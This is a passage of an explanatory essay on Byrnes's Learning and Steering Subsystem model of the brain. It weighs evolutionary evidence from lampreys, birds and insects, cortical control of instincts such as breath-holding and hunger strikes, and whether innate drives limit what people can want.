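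The evidence extends further back to lampreys, jawless fish that separated from our own line about 560 million years ago, according to Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*. A lamprey's small pallium has three layers and contains a visual area that preserves the layout of the retina, a motor area, and an area for touch between them. On MacLean's account, a lamprey should have nothing this similar to a neocortex. Electrically stimulating the motor area made lampreys move their eyes, mouth or trunk, or begin to swim.

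The lamprey's striatum is even more like a mammal's. In both, one set of output neurons promotes movement and another restrains it, and dopamine affects the two sets differently. Suryanarayana and colleagues think evolution kept this arrangement and added more copies of it as animals acquired more kinds of movement.

Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023), in *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, compared gene activity in about 73,000 cells from adult lamprey brains with a similar atlas of the mouse. The cells fell into much the same broad families in both animals. But they found no sign of the cerebellum's characteristic neurons in the lamprey, and concluded that the first vertebrates probably lacked them too. So at least one large part of Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, the cerebellum, seems to have evolved later than the rest.

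In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, Cisek (2019) thinks the lamprey's pallium and the mammalian cortex match in too many details of their connections, synapses and chemistry for the resemblance to have evolved separately by coincidence.

Cisek also explains how brains could change without gaining new layers. Evolution can only alter how an existing animal develops, so every new structure starts as a variation within an old one. In his reconstruction, the cerebral hemispheres began as an outgrowth of the hypothalamus that used smell to help an animal decide whether to keep feeding or search elsewhere. One part of the pallium guided feeding and later became the olfactory cortex and the insula. Another guided navigation and became the hippocampus. The tissue beneath them determined which action the animal took and became the striatum and pallidum.

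*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) reports that specialists in the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject the idea that new brain structures were added on top of old ones. Introductory psychology textbooks still widely teach this idea.

### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

Birds pose a problem for any theory that ties intelligence to the neocortex. They have no six-layered cortex, and most of their pallium consists of clumps of neurons, but some species rival monkeys and apes in intelligence. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the clumps form circuits much like those in mammals. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. According to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, Karten concluded that birds and mammals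 had inherited this circuit from a common ancestor.

Other anatomists disagreed because the two circuits grow from different parts of the embryo. The neocortex comes from the upper part of the pallium, while the main sensory region in birds comes from the lower part, which in mammals mostly produces the olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala.

Three papers in the same issue of *Science* addressed the question in February 2025. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, injected embryos with a chemical that labels newly formed cells to see when each part of the circuit appeared. In mice, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form after several other kinds. In the main sensory region of chicks, these neurons form first, and the neurons of a second sensory region form in yet another order. In geckos,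 one circuit forms in the mammalian order and another in the order of the chick's main region.

The stem cells differ too. A single mouse stem cell can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, while a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately and came to resemble each other because they do similar work.

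This conclusion relies on the assumption that an inherited circuit would keep developing in the same way. Evolution might instead have changed the order in which the circuit is built while preserving the finished circuit, and the team concedes that its methods cannot rule out a common origin. The gecko's first circuit develops much like a mammal's, which could mean that reptiles and mammals inherited at least that one from a common ancestor.

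*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi et al., 2025) compared cell types across the pallium of chickens, mice and lizards. Most inhibitory neurons had clear counterparts in all three, as did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus. Most other excitatory neurons had diverged, but neurons in the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium outside Karten's basic circuit, resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

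*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) reports the same match by a different method. It uses deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when a cell uses a gene. The bird pallium therefore probably contains some cell types that birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor, even if their sensory circuits evolved separately.

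If evolution produced a similar circuit more than once, that circuit is probably a good general design for handling sensory signals. This would support the two-part model, since a learning algorithm needs such a design, but only modestly, since a circuit with plenty of innate knowledge would need one too.

Another result from the chicken, however, weakens Byrnes's rule of sorting brain regions mainly by embryonic origin. Two of the chicken's sensory regions grow from different parts of the pallium and contain mostly different cells until shortly before hatching. In adults, Zaremba and colleagues found several types of neuron in both regions, and most types in the largest shared group showed no significant difference in gene activity between the two regions. Embryonic origin is evidently an imperfect guide to what a neuron becomes, but this doesn't refute Byrnes's sorting, because both regions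 are on the learning side of his border.

### A border between computations

Chen and Macosko call the line between their two subsystems "computational rather than phylogenetic", meaning that it depends on how a region works, not when it evolved. The subsystems therefore don't match MacLean's layers. The model places the striatum, which is in MacLean's bottom layer, in the learning subsystem with the neocortex. The hippocampus is also in the learning subsystem, but the hypothalamus, which many versions of the triune brain include in the limbic system, is in the steering subsystem.

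The steering side also includes more than base urges. Chen and Macosko place compassion and curiosity there along with hunger. Byrnes and Hawkins hold similar two-part views, but Byrnes criticises Hawkins for seeming to locate nobler aims in the "new brain".

Byrnes proposes that the first vertebrates already had a simple learning algorithm in their pallium, steered by a simple hypothalamus and brainstem. The lamprey evidence shows that these parts are ancient, but not that the early pallium learned from scratch. In Cisek's reconstruction, the early pallium produced various actions in response to smells, and those responses could have been innate.

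This could be tested in living lampreys. Young sea lampreys filter food from the water, then change form and start attacking fish. If Byrnes is right, a lamprey whose pallium was removed just after this change should still be able to attach to its first fish. If it couldn't, and loss of smell did not explain the failure, the pallium would seem to contain part of an instinct.

### The forebrain's share of the brain

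Byrnes compares how much of the brain the telencephalon (the cerebral hemispheres) takes up in different animals. The last column, calculated from his figures, gives the volume of telencephalon for each cubic centimetre of the rest of the brain.

| Animal | Telencephalon's share of brain volume | Cubic centimetres per cubic centimetre of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 6.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 79% | 3.8 |
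| Certain parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
| Chicken | 51% | 1.0 |
| Crocodile | 45% | 0.8 |
| Frog | 22% | 0.3 |

He infers that recognisably intelligent and flexible behaviour needs a greatly enlarged Learning Subsystem. Parrots are the best evidence, because their line separated from ours long ago. Parrots and apes seem to have independently evolved an enlargement of the same part of the brain, and both are good at solving new problems.

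The telencephalon's share of the brain is only eight percentage points higher in humans than in chimpanzees, but humans have nearly twice as much telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. The percentages also don't measure absolute size. A parrot's brain is much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and Zaremba and colleagues note that researchers attribute birds' intelligence partly to how densely their neurons are packed. A neuron count would therefore be a better measure of capacity than volume.

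The telencephalon only roughly matches the Learning Subsystem. It includes the pallidum, which Byrnes has removed from the learning side, and leaves out the cerebellum. Six kinds of animal are also too few to separate intelligence from other things that vary with brain size. In mammals, for example, the cortex tends to take up a larger share of larger brains, regardless of how the animal uses it.

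Even a perfect correlation with intelligence would not favour Byrnes's view over the "pretrained" view, since a large telencephalon could be useful on either.

### The insect mushroom body

Byrnes extends the division to insects, as do Chen and Macosko. The fruit fly's mushroom body, with its partly random wiring, learns about smells, while the lateral horn handles innate reactions to them. Byrnes also suggests that the mushroom body and the cortex descend from the same structure. The last common ancestor of insects and mammals would then have had some kind of Learning Subsystem perhaps 700 million years ago.

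The main evidence comes from *Platynereis*, a marine relative of the earthworm that also has mushroom bodies. In 2010 Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and colleagues mapped the activity of many genes in its larval brain. They combined images from many larvae into one average brain to see which genes were active in the same cells. The developing mushroom bodies had a combination of active genes much like that of the developing vertebrate pallium, and they were in a corresponding position. The team concluded that both structures evolved from a centre in the common ancestor that processed smells and other sensory signals.

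In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued that another pair of structures, the insect's central complex and the vertebrate's basal ganglia, also share an origin. Both help select actions and depend on dopamine, and related genes help build them. If Strausfeld and Hirth are right, insects and vertebrates may have inherited several parts of the forebrain from a common ancestor, which would make a shared origin for the mushroom body and the pallium more plausible.

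However, shared genes are weaker evidence of a common origin than they seem. Insects and vertebrates use versions of the same gene, *Pax6*, to start building an eye, yet the insect's compound eye and the vertebrate's camera-like eye evolved separately. Similarly, an ancestor could have used a set of genes to mark out the front of its nervous system, and its descendants could have evolved different learning centres there.

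The animals between insects and vertebrates on the family tree are a further problem. Cisek notes that only a few lineages have a centralised brain, which is easier to explain if brains arose several times than if most lineages lost one. He also describes the ancestor of all chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, as having little more than a simple hypothalamus, a hindbrain and a spinal cord. If this animal's own ancestors had a true learning centre, that centre must have shrunk almost to nothing and later grown back. Suryanarayana and colleagues mention recent signs of a small telencephalon-like region in amphioxus, a fishlike relative of vertebrates that many biologists use as a stand-in for the chordate ancestor. Such a region could be a remnant of an older centre or the beginning of a new one.

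Separate origins currently seem at least as likely as common descent. The two-part model is compatible with either, and separate origins might even support it. If flies and vertebrates independently evolved one pathway for learned responses to smell and another for innate ones, the division would look like a good solution to a common problem.

Byrnes also mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 2010, Heon-ick Ha and colleagues described separate pathways in the worm for learned and innate responses to smell. Byrnes admits he doesn't know how far the learning pathway starts from scratch. The worm has only 302 neurons, which connect in largely the same way in every animal, so its learning probably adjusts a circuit that the genome has already built. An animal can therefore have separate pathways for learned and innate responses without learning from scratch.

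### Whether MacLean's error survives

Critics could say that "learning above, instinct below" is the triune brain with new labels. Byrnes admits that his Steering Subsystem looks suspiciously like MacLean's reptilian brain, and that his Learning Subsystem looks like MacLean's other two layers combined.

The evolutionary objection to MacLean's triune brain mostly doesn't apply to the two-part model, which doesn't depend on new brains being added on top of old ones, as his theory did. Some parts of the brain did evolve before others; if Cisek is right, the hypothalamus came before the pallium, and the cerebellum came after both. But this order has nothing to do with reptiles and mammals, and the model's predictions would be the same if every part had appeared at once.

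The charge is stronger when it concerns how neatly functions follow anatomy. Cisek warns that evolution does not divide a brain into the functions an engineer would choose, because each part develops inside a system that is already working. "Learning" and "instinct" might be functions an engineer would choose. For example, the cortical amygdala grows from the pallium, yet it drives unlearned reactions to smell.

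Byrnes's argument rests on what the genome can specify, not on the order in which parts of the brain evolved. It can therefore allow a few exceptions close to the senses, such as the cortical amygdala, regardless of when they evolved. A lamprey with a visual pallium is a bigger problem for MacLean, whose model depends on that order.

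## How far the cortex can override innate drives

The belief that people can hold back their instincts predates MacLean and is partly right, although he was wrong about how the brain evolved. The cortex sends fibres directly to regions that produce innate behaviour. In rats, fibres from two areas of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, end mainly in one part of the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that triggers escape. *Emotion and the Cardiovascular System* describes strong projections to the same part in macaques. One source of these projections has no apparent counterpart in rats, so rodent experiments may miss some of the control that primates have. Other prefrontal fibres reach the hypothalamus, and the motor cortex sends fibres to the brainstem and spinal cord.

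In *The Faustian Bargain of Learned Motor Behavior*, Loeb (2018) argues that an animal can use its memories to choose an action only if it can first hold back its faster innate reactions. The cortex would therefore have to inhibit the older systems and then activate the parts it needs. Loeb thinks this is also why a human infant is helpless for so long while a newborn colt can run within minutes. The argument is plausible, but his short essay contains no new data.

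Older experiments on cats suggest that this restraint is continuous. In 1928 Philip Bard removed the cerebral hemispheres of cats, which then hissed, arched their backs and lashed out at the slightest touch. The rage persisted as long as the back of the hypothalamus remained connected to the brainstem. But when Bard and Vernon Mountcastle removed only the neocortex twenty years later, their cats became unusually placid. The cats became enraged after the two also removed older parts of the forebrain, such as the amygdala. Much of the restraint in cats therefore seems to come from outside the neocortex.

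### Learning to ignore a shadow

The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a cluster of mostly inhibitory neurons beside the thalamus, can stop a mouse from fleeing a looming disk. It receives signals from the retina and inhibits the superior colliculus, which triggers the escape. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) found that stimulating the vLGN stopped mice from escaping, while suppressing it made them flee more readily.

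Learning can strengthen this brake, as Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overwriting an instinct*. Mice that can reach a shelter often keep running from the disk through several sessions, so the team put a barrier in the way. They then showed the mice disks of increasing contrast, 90 seconds apart, and nothing bad happened. After removing the barrier, they showed 6 to 10 disks at full contrast, and the mice rarely ran.

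The researchers used light to silence different parts of the circuit at different stages. "Higher visual areas" in the table means a group of areas beside the primary visual cortex.

| What the team silenced | When | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | Before learning | Fled as usual |
| Higher visual areas | During learning | Kept fleeing afterwards |
| Higher visual areas | After learning | Still ignored the disk |
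| Fibres from these areas to the vLGN | During learning | Kept fleeing afterwards |
| Fibres from these areas to the colliculus | During learning | Learned normally |
| The vLGN | After learning | Fled again until the light went off |

Most groups had only 6 to 11 mice, but other experiments in the study support the same conclusion. Activating the vLGN neurons that receive fibres from the higher visual areas stopped untrained mice from running. Destroying those neurons before training impaired learning. As mice learned, the same neurons responded more strongly to the disk, even when the team blocked input from the cortex. The mice therefore needed the cortex to learn, but the lasting change was in the vLGN.

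Before learning, neighbouring neurons seem to inhibit these cells. During learning, endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like signals, reduce this inhibition for a long time. The cells then fire more when the disk appears and inhibit the colliculus more strongly. Blocking endocannabinoids in the vLGN impaired learning, while a drug that imitates them stopped untrained mice from fleeing.

In Byrnes's model, the hypothalamus and brainstem usually teach the cortex. In this experiment, the cortex helped teach a nucleus outside his Learning Subsystem. Byrnes could call the change a counter, since it turns one reaction down, and nothing in his model prevents the cortex from adjusting one. But the result shows that the cortex can help change an innate reaction, so that the cortex no longer has to suppress it each time.

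Fear of the disk can also return by a different route. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, mice gradually stopped reacting to the disk after seeing it repeatedly, but started again once the researchers paired it with a shock. Responses in the colliculus and periaqueductal grey had weakened, and they stayed weak after the fear returned. The renewed fear depended on a group of hippocampal neurons that the innate fear had not required. A learned fear seems to have replaced the innate one, which remained weakened.

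The vLGN can also drive fear as well as suppress it. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that some of its neurons drive fear in mice placed at a height. It is also unclear whether people learn to ignore threats in the same way. Mederos's team plans to study these circuits in humans, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *scientists discover brain mechanism helps overcome fear*.

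### Prefrontal control of social avoidance

The prefrontal cortex helps mice approach other mice by inhibiting the periaqueductal grey, and losing fights can weaken this inhibition. In *Prefrontal cortical control of a brainstem social behavior circuit*, Franklin, Silva and colleagues (2016) put an aggressive male behind a wire mesh in another male's cage for five minutes, then let him out to attack for ten, daily for three days. A week later, the defeated mice spent less time investigating an aggressor behind the mesh and retreated more often. They also avoided a female, but not an unfamiliar object.

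The team then blocked signals from prefrontal fibres in the periaqueductal grey of mice that had not been defeated. These mice became as wary as the defeated ones, and more neurons there became active. Blocking the signals had no further effect on defeated mice, which suggests that they had already lost this prefrontal restraint.

These prefrontal fibres are excitatory, so it was not obvious how they could restrain anything. Recordings from brain slices suggested that they mainly reduce the excitatory signals that neurons in the periaqueductal grey receive from elsewhere. Defeat weakened the prefrontal cortex's response to signals from the thalamus, but did not seem to weaken the prefrontal fibres themselves.

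Other work shows that the prefrontal cortex can promote avoidance as well as restrain it. *Neural Circuits Underlying Social Fear in Rodents* describes an experiment in which prefrontal neurons fired more during social avoidance, and inhibiting them restored social contact. Different groups of prefrontal neurons may have opposite effects. A study of hamsters provides some evidence that the prefrontal cortex can protect against the effects of social defeat. In *Activity of a vmPFC-DRN Pathway Corresponds With Resistance to Acute Social Defeat*, Grizzell, Clarity and colleagues (2020) report that dominant hamsters show fewer signs of anxiety after a defeat than subordinates do, but lose this advantage when researchers inhibit part of their prefrontal cortex.

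### Holding one's breath

People can easily stop breathing, but not for long. In *Breath-holding and its breakpoint*, Parkes (2005) reports that people breathing ordinary air often last only 20 to 45 seconds and rarely more than a minute. Several things extend that time:

| Condition | Effect on the length of the hold |
|---|---|
| Distraction, such as mental arithmetic | 13% to 19% longer |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 37% longer |
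| Hyperventilating first | Nearly twice as long |
| Breathing extra oxygen first | Nearly twice as long, and about 4 minutes in one set of experiments |
| Numbing the nerves to the diaphragm | About twice as long in three people |
| Numbing two pairs of nerves that carry sensations from the chest and throat | About three times as long in three people |

Holding one's breath keeps the brainstem's breathing rhythm from moving the chest but does not stop the rhythm. The heart normally speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath, and Parkes and colleagues found that this pattern persisted from the start of long breath-holds in ten people.

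The breaking point does not come at a fixed level of oxygen or carbon dioxide. In a 1954 experiment that Parkes describes, eight people held their breath to their limit, then took eight breaths of a gas low in oxygen and high in carbon dioxide. Their blood gases got worse, yet they could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds. *Prior oxygenation, but not chemoreflex responsiveness, determines breath‐hold duration during voluntary apnea* (Bruce, Vanden Berg and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that the strength of a person's breathing reflex did not determine how long they lasted. Signals from the diaphragm may contribute to the discomfort, though experiments that paralysed people's muscles gave conflicting results.

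Motivation matters most near the end of a breath-hold. *The application of breath-holding in sports* divides the hold into an easy phase and a struggle phase, which begins with the first involuntary breathing movement. The length of the struggle phase depends partly on willpower. In elite divers, it makes up about half of a maximal hold, according to *Respiratory system responses to a maximal apnoea*.

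Parkes concludes that normal adults apparently cannot hold their breath until they pass out. *Breath-hold diving* says that blackouts have become common among top competitors who can suppress the urge to breathe, so divers may be an exception. But these blackouts tend to happen during the ascent, when falling pressure makes less of the oxygen in the lungs available to the blood, so they don't show that the same divers could hold their breath until they passed out on land.

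### Smiles and hunger strikes

Some strokes leave a person unable to smile on request with one side of the face, although both sides move when they hear a joke. The damage usually affects the motor cortex or the fibres that run from it to the brainstem. In 1992, Hopf and colleagues described patients with the opposite problem, who can pose a smile but hardly move one side of the face when they are amused.

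Voluntary and spontaneous smiles must therefore reach the same facial muscles by at least partly separate routes. Damage to the frontal lobe can also impair spontaneous smiles, so they don't come from the brainstem alone. But the separate routes suggest that voluntary control of an expression is different from control of the emotion behind it.

People can refuse food for much longer than they can refuse to breathe. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died after 46 to 73 days on a hunger strike, demanding to be treated as political prisoners. Their deaths show that a person can refuse food until they starve to death. They may not have felt intense hunger throughout, though, because hunger often fades after the first few days of a fast.

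Eating may be easier to resist than breathing because a person must take a series of actions to find food and bring it to the mouth, while breathing continues unless something stops it. A hunger striker can refuse to take those actions without having to stop an automatic rhythm. In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem in rats. The rats still swallowed sugar solution that the researchers put in their mouths, but they did not feed themselves.

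Cases like these are easier to compare if suppressing an act is kept separate from suppressing a feeling or changing a drive.

| Case | The act | The feeling | The drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding one's breath | Stops briefly | Grows stronger, though distraction may ease it | Continues |
| Posing a smile | Under voluntary control | Need not change | No evidence of change |
| Hunger strike | Eating stops, sometimes until death | Hunger often fades | The body still needs food |
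| Mouse and shadow | Running stops | Unknown | The innate reaction to this threat weakens |

The human cases provide good evidence that people can voluntarily control their actions, but much less evidence that they can control their feelings. Only the mouse experiments directly show a lasting change in an innate circuit, and those mice may still have feared other threats.

### Two explanations of a hunger strike

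A common explanation of a hunger strike is that reason overcomes instinct. An innate drive makes the prisoner want to eat, but reflection leads them to a different goal, and the cortex restrains the older parts of the brain. On this view, the wish for political recognition need not come from any drive, or at least does not depend on one for its strength.

Byrnes rejects this explanation. In a passage he rewrote in June 2026, he says that hunger and the desire for freedom both come ultimately from innate drives. Learned ideas connect freedom to something that already feels good or bad, such as other people's admiration. The prisoner refuses food as long as the drives behind the hunger strike outweigh hunger. Byrnes asks why else the prisoner would care about freedom rather than ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. This question is part of his broader case that all motives trace back to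 innate drives.

In Byrnes's account, the cortex plays an active part. It supplies the idea of freedom, imagines the consequences of a strike and works out how to keep going. But the Steering Subsystem helps to score each thought, so the cortex cannot pursue a plan whose final score is bad. Byrnes therefore objects to treating the two subsystems as rival agents. He thinks a person could even decide to surgically alter their own Steering Subsystem, if that subsystem rated the idea highly enough.

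### Willpower and the sense of "me"

If the striker's two desires both come from innate drives, it is puzzling that one of them can make long-term plans while the other feels like a dumb urge. Byrnes's answer depends on whether a thought includes the person thinking it. He explains this in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* with someone who wants to get up for a train but is enjoying a soft pillow:

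1. The thought "me getting up" is attractive, partly because the person would like to be someone who gets up on time. The softness of the pillow is attractive too, but thinking about it doesn't require any thought of oneself.
2. Both thoughts prompt planning. The person might look for a way to get moving, or for a reason to stay in bed for five more minutes.
3. The best plans involve managing one's own mind, for instance by promising oneself a coffee at the station. Such plans bring thoughts of oneself to mind.
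4. Thinking "me staying in bed" is unattractive, so elaborate plans to stay there tend to collapse. Plans to get up do not have this problem.
5. The simplest plan is to keep attention fixed on "me getting up" so that the pillow cannot intrude. Byrnes thinks this is what people call willpower.

This difference favors social drives because people strongly associate thoughts of themselves with how they look to others. A hunger striker can make a public vow, avoid the smell of food and think about comrades, while someone secretly planning to break the strike would have to picture themselves giving up.

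To explain why willpower often fails, Byrnes adds another innate drive that makes controlling one's attention unpleasant. As an invented example, suppose the thought of getting up has a value of 5 and the effort of holding it in mind subtracts 2, leaving the plan with a value of 3. If the person is tired and the effort subtracts 6, the value falls to −1 and they drop the plan. If they put in less effort, their attention may return to the pillow.

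Byrnes suggests that the drive to avoid mental effort evolved because forced concentration blocks stray thoughts that might be useful. He doubts it exists to save energy, since the whole brain uses about 20 watts while a runner may use 800. A signal in the brainstem could track the effort and lower the value of a thought accordingly, but he says nobody seems to have looked for one.

In *The Active Self*, Byrnes uses the same difference to explain why only one side feels like "me". He argues that people notice planning in their own minds and attribute it to an inner self that wants things. They count a desire as their own if it still appeals to them when they think about themselves pursuing it. Otherwise it seems like an outside force. The boundary between "me" and "my urges" is therefore part of a learned model of the mind and need not match any boundary in the brain.

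One of his examples is an imagined but familiar lapse by a smoker who is trying to quit. The smoker empties their father's bag, takes a cigarette from the bottom, puts everything back, and then says they did it without thinking. The plan had several steps and required knowledge of the world, so planning does not always serve the desires that feel like one's own.

### Can the evidence decide between them?

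Both explanations allow the cortex to restrain the brainstem, but they disagree about where the goal comes from. Neither Bard's cat experiments nor the circuit experiments measured this, so they do not decide between them. In Franklin's mice, prefrontal restraint allowed one animal to approach another. This at least shows that the cortex can restrain an innate reaction without anything like a moral principle, and perhaps in support of another innate tendency.

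Direct stimulation of the human cortex doesn't settle the question either. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated part of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in two people with epilepsy. Both felt that a challenge was coming and felt determined to overcome it. This region evidently contributes to perseverance, but Byrnes would also expect determined thoughts to involve the cortex.

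People seem to do whatever they most want, so philosophers have long found it puzzling that anyone could act against their strongest desire. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* uses models and evidence from neuroscience to argue that people cannot do this in the moment. Byrnes's account fits this view, because the plan with the higher value at the time wins. But if researchers infer the strength of a drive only from which plan wins, his explanation of a hunger strike will fit any outcome. They can test it only if they can measure the drives beforehand.

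Evidence that attention takes effort, as Byrnes proposes, would support his account of willpower, but it would not show where the striker's goal came from. A stronger test would compare people who accept the same reasons for a strike but differ in how much they want others' approval. If they are motivated by a desire for approval, those who want it less should give up sooner. If they don't, Byrnes could still say that compassion or some other innate drive kept them going, and he admits that nobody yet has a full list of human drives. The result would count against him only if he had named the relevant drives before the test.

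## How far innate signals limit what a person can want

Whether a hunger striker's longing for freedom comes from an innate drive is part of a broader question about how evaluation signals shape wants. The weak claim that no wants would form without these signals is easy to confuse with the strong claim that the signals largely determine which wants form, but the strong claim does not follow from the weak one.

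The weak claim would be true if a newborn with every evaluation signal switched off grew up wanting nothing, though this experiment is impossible. To test the strong claim, researchers would leave the signals alone and change the child's upbringing. If the strong claim is true, the child would still end up wanting much the same things.

Byrnes says that all motivation ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. This is the weak claim plus a claim about where in the brain motivation originates. He also thinks that innate rewards have an outsized effect on people's goals, though other things affect them too. This brings his view closer to the strong claim.

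### Byrnes's three arguments

If someone explains why they care about freedom, a listener can always ask why they care about that reason. Byrnes imagines telling a person to put pebbles in their ears because their ears should have pebbles in them, a reason that only repeats the claim. He argues that the reasons must eventually end in something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive.

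The reasons may have to end somewhere, but they don't necessarily end in something innate. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of. One of his examples was a man who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. Byrnes could reply that the longing would never have formed without innate rewards along the way. That would defend the weak claim, but it wouldn't explain why this man misses the sea while another former sailor is glad to be ashore.

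Byrnes next argues that if MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, always received zero reward, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This is right for a program of that design, because every plan would have the same expected reward.

But the example doesn't support the strong claim. Chen and Macosko trace all the strategies of a similar program, AlphaZero, back to its reward, which is +1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A program rewarded for winning at Go, however, learns to seek quite different things on the way to a win.

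The third argument relies on the philosopher David Hume's point that facts alone do not imply what ought to be. Byrnes says that prediction gives the cortex only facts, though he admits that not everyone accepts Hume's rule. Even if the rule is correct, it applies to arguments, not causes. A thermostat turns on the heating without deducing that it should, and a burst of dopamine is as much a fact as a prediction is.

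Biological evidence bears more directly on the strong claim, because a large and varied set of drives could limit wants more tightly than a few crude ones. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. Chen and Macosko cite case reports of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. However, the current may have affected neighbouring regions too, and a feeling of generosity doesn't determine whom the person helps.

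Byrnes also points to psychopaths who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but have no desire for either. He says that classes meant to teach them empathy only made them better at faking it. If so, knowledge and training cannot replace a missing drive. But he relies on his own acquaintances and a popular book, so the example illustrates his claim more than it tests it.

### Motives from the cortex itself

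In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins describes the cortex as a learned model of the world, with no goals, values or emotions of its own. Yet he treats this model as who we are, and hopes that we can resist the old brain's urges and pursue knowledge instead. Byrnes calls this a contradiction, since a model without goals could not hope for a better future or work against the brainstem. Hawkins could avoid the contradiction by saying that the cortex uses one innate drive, such as curiosity, against another, such as greed, but that would be close to Byrnes's own view.

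Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, offers a more radical alternative. It treats a preference as a kind of prediction. An animal "expects" to be warm, and when it is cold it acts to make the expectation come true. Part of the cost of a plan is

cost = Σ q(o) × ln(q(o) / p(o))

where o is a possible outcome, q(o) is its probability under the plan, p(o) is how strongly the animal expects it in general, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. If p is 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold, a plan certain to lead to warmth costs ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. A plan certain to lead to cold costs ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30, so the animal seeks warmth. If p were 0.5 for both, each plan would cost 0.69, and the animal would have no reason to prefer warmth.

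Something therefore has to set p. In active inference, evolution sets some of these expectations, such as a normal body temperature, and these do the same job as innate drives. The theory is thus close to the weak claim, but it leaves more room for learned wants because experience can also change p. However, people often expect things they dread, such as failing an exam, so the theory has to separate expectations that act as preferences from ordinary forecasts.

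Curiosity is the most plausible candidate for a motive that arises within the cortex. When a reader suggested this to Byrnes, he distinguished learning, which reduces prediction errors by changing connections, from a desire to reduce those errors, which is a motive that affects decisions. He doubted that people have such a general desire, because they seek novelty and rarely spend all day in a dark room, where everything is predictable. However, people do dislike being confused.

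He accepted that signals about the cortex's activity help determine rewards. He also conceded that it is a little arbitrary whether the circuit connecting those signals to rewards counts as part of the cortex or the brainstem, though he usually finds the brainstem more sensible. His claim about location is therefore partly a matter of labelling.

Experiments with artificial agents show how much a learner can contribute to its own rewards. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained programs in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, without access to the score. The only reward was the program's own error in predicting what would happen next. Many of the programs still made good progress, although they could get stuck at a screen showing random images, which never became predictable. The programs needed a reward, as the weak claim says, but what earned it changed as they learned. If human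 curiosity works similarly, the brainstem may make surprise rewarding while the cortex determines what counts as surprising.

### Learned values

Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. It holds that crude innate rewards and a lot of experience produce many separate values, each tied to certain contexts. A taste for juice might form like this:

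1. A toddler drinks some juice, and the sugar triggers an innate reward.
2. The reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to the drink, such as reaching for a pouch that was in view.
3. After many repetitions, this activity becomes a "shard", which similar situations activate.
4. The child later learns to plan. The shard then adds weight to plans that lead to juice, while other shards may add weight against them.

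On this account, the child comes to want juice rather than reward, and an adult may refuse a drug that they know would be intensely pleasant. Byrnes agrees in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, where he says that whether an imaginary woman called Carol takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her now, which is a different question from whether cocaine would reward her later.

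The theories differ more over the innate part. Turner endorsed a reader's summary that people and chimpanzees want different things mainly because human learning is scaled up and the environments differ, while the innate nudges have hardly changed. Byrnes expects a much more intricate set of drives, as do Chen and Macosko. Asterisk proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which would help decide between these views.

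ErisApprentice (2024) argues in *Shard Theory* that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it neglects top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less tied to particular contexts. Another critic thinks that people learn most of their values through language and social life, and that innate drives only anchor them. Both points would give learning an even larger role in shaping what people want.

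Byrnes's own model also leaves a lot to learning. The Steering Subsystem often accepts a learned predictor's score, and Byrnes suspects that it can also mix that score with its own. The simplest mixture would be

v = w × g + (1 − w) × s

where v is the verdict, g is the learned predictor's guess, s is the score from innate circuits, and w, between 0 and 1, is how far the Steering Subsystem defers. If w is 1, the verdict equals the guess. A reader asked whether all the information that selects thoughts then comes from the Learning Subsystem, even though it passes through the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes answered that, within the limits of the model, it basically does.

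If the Steering Subsystem always deferred to the guess, a learned want could last indefinitely, which would explain why the banker misses the sea. But if w is 0.9 and the innate circuits contribute no signal, so that s is 0, the verdict is 10% lower than the guess. With a learning rate of 0.5, the guess then falls by 5% each time the thought occurs and halves after about 14 occurrences. How free people are to want things without innate support therefore depends heavily on w, which nobody has measured.

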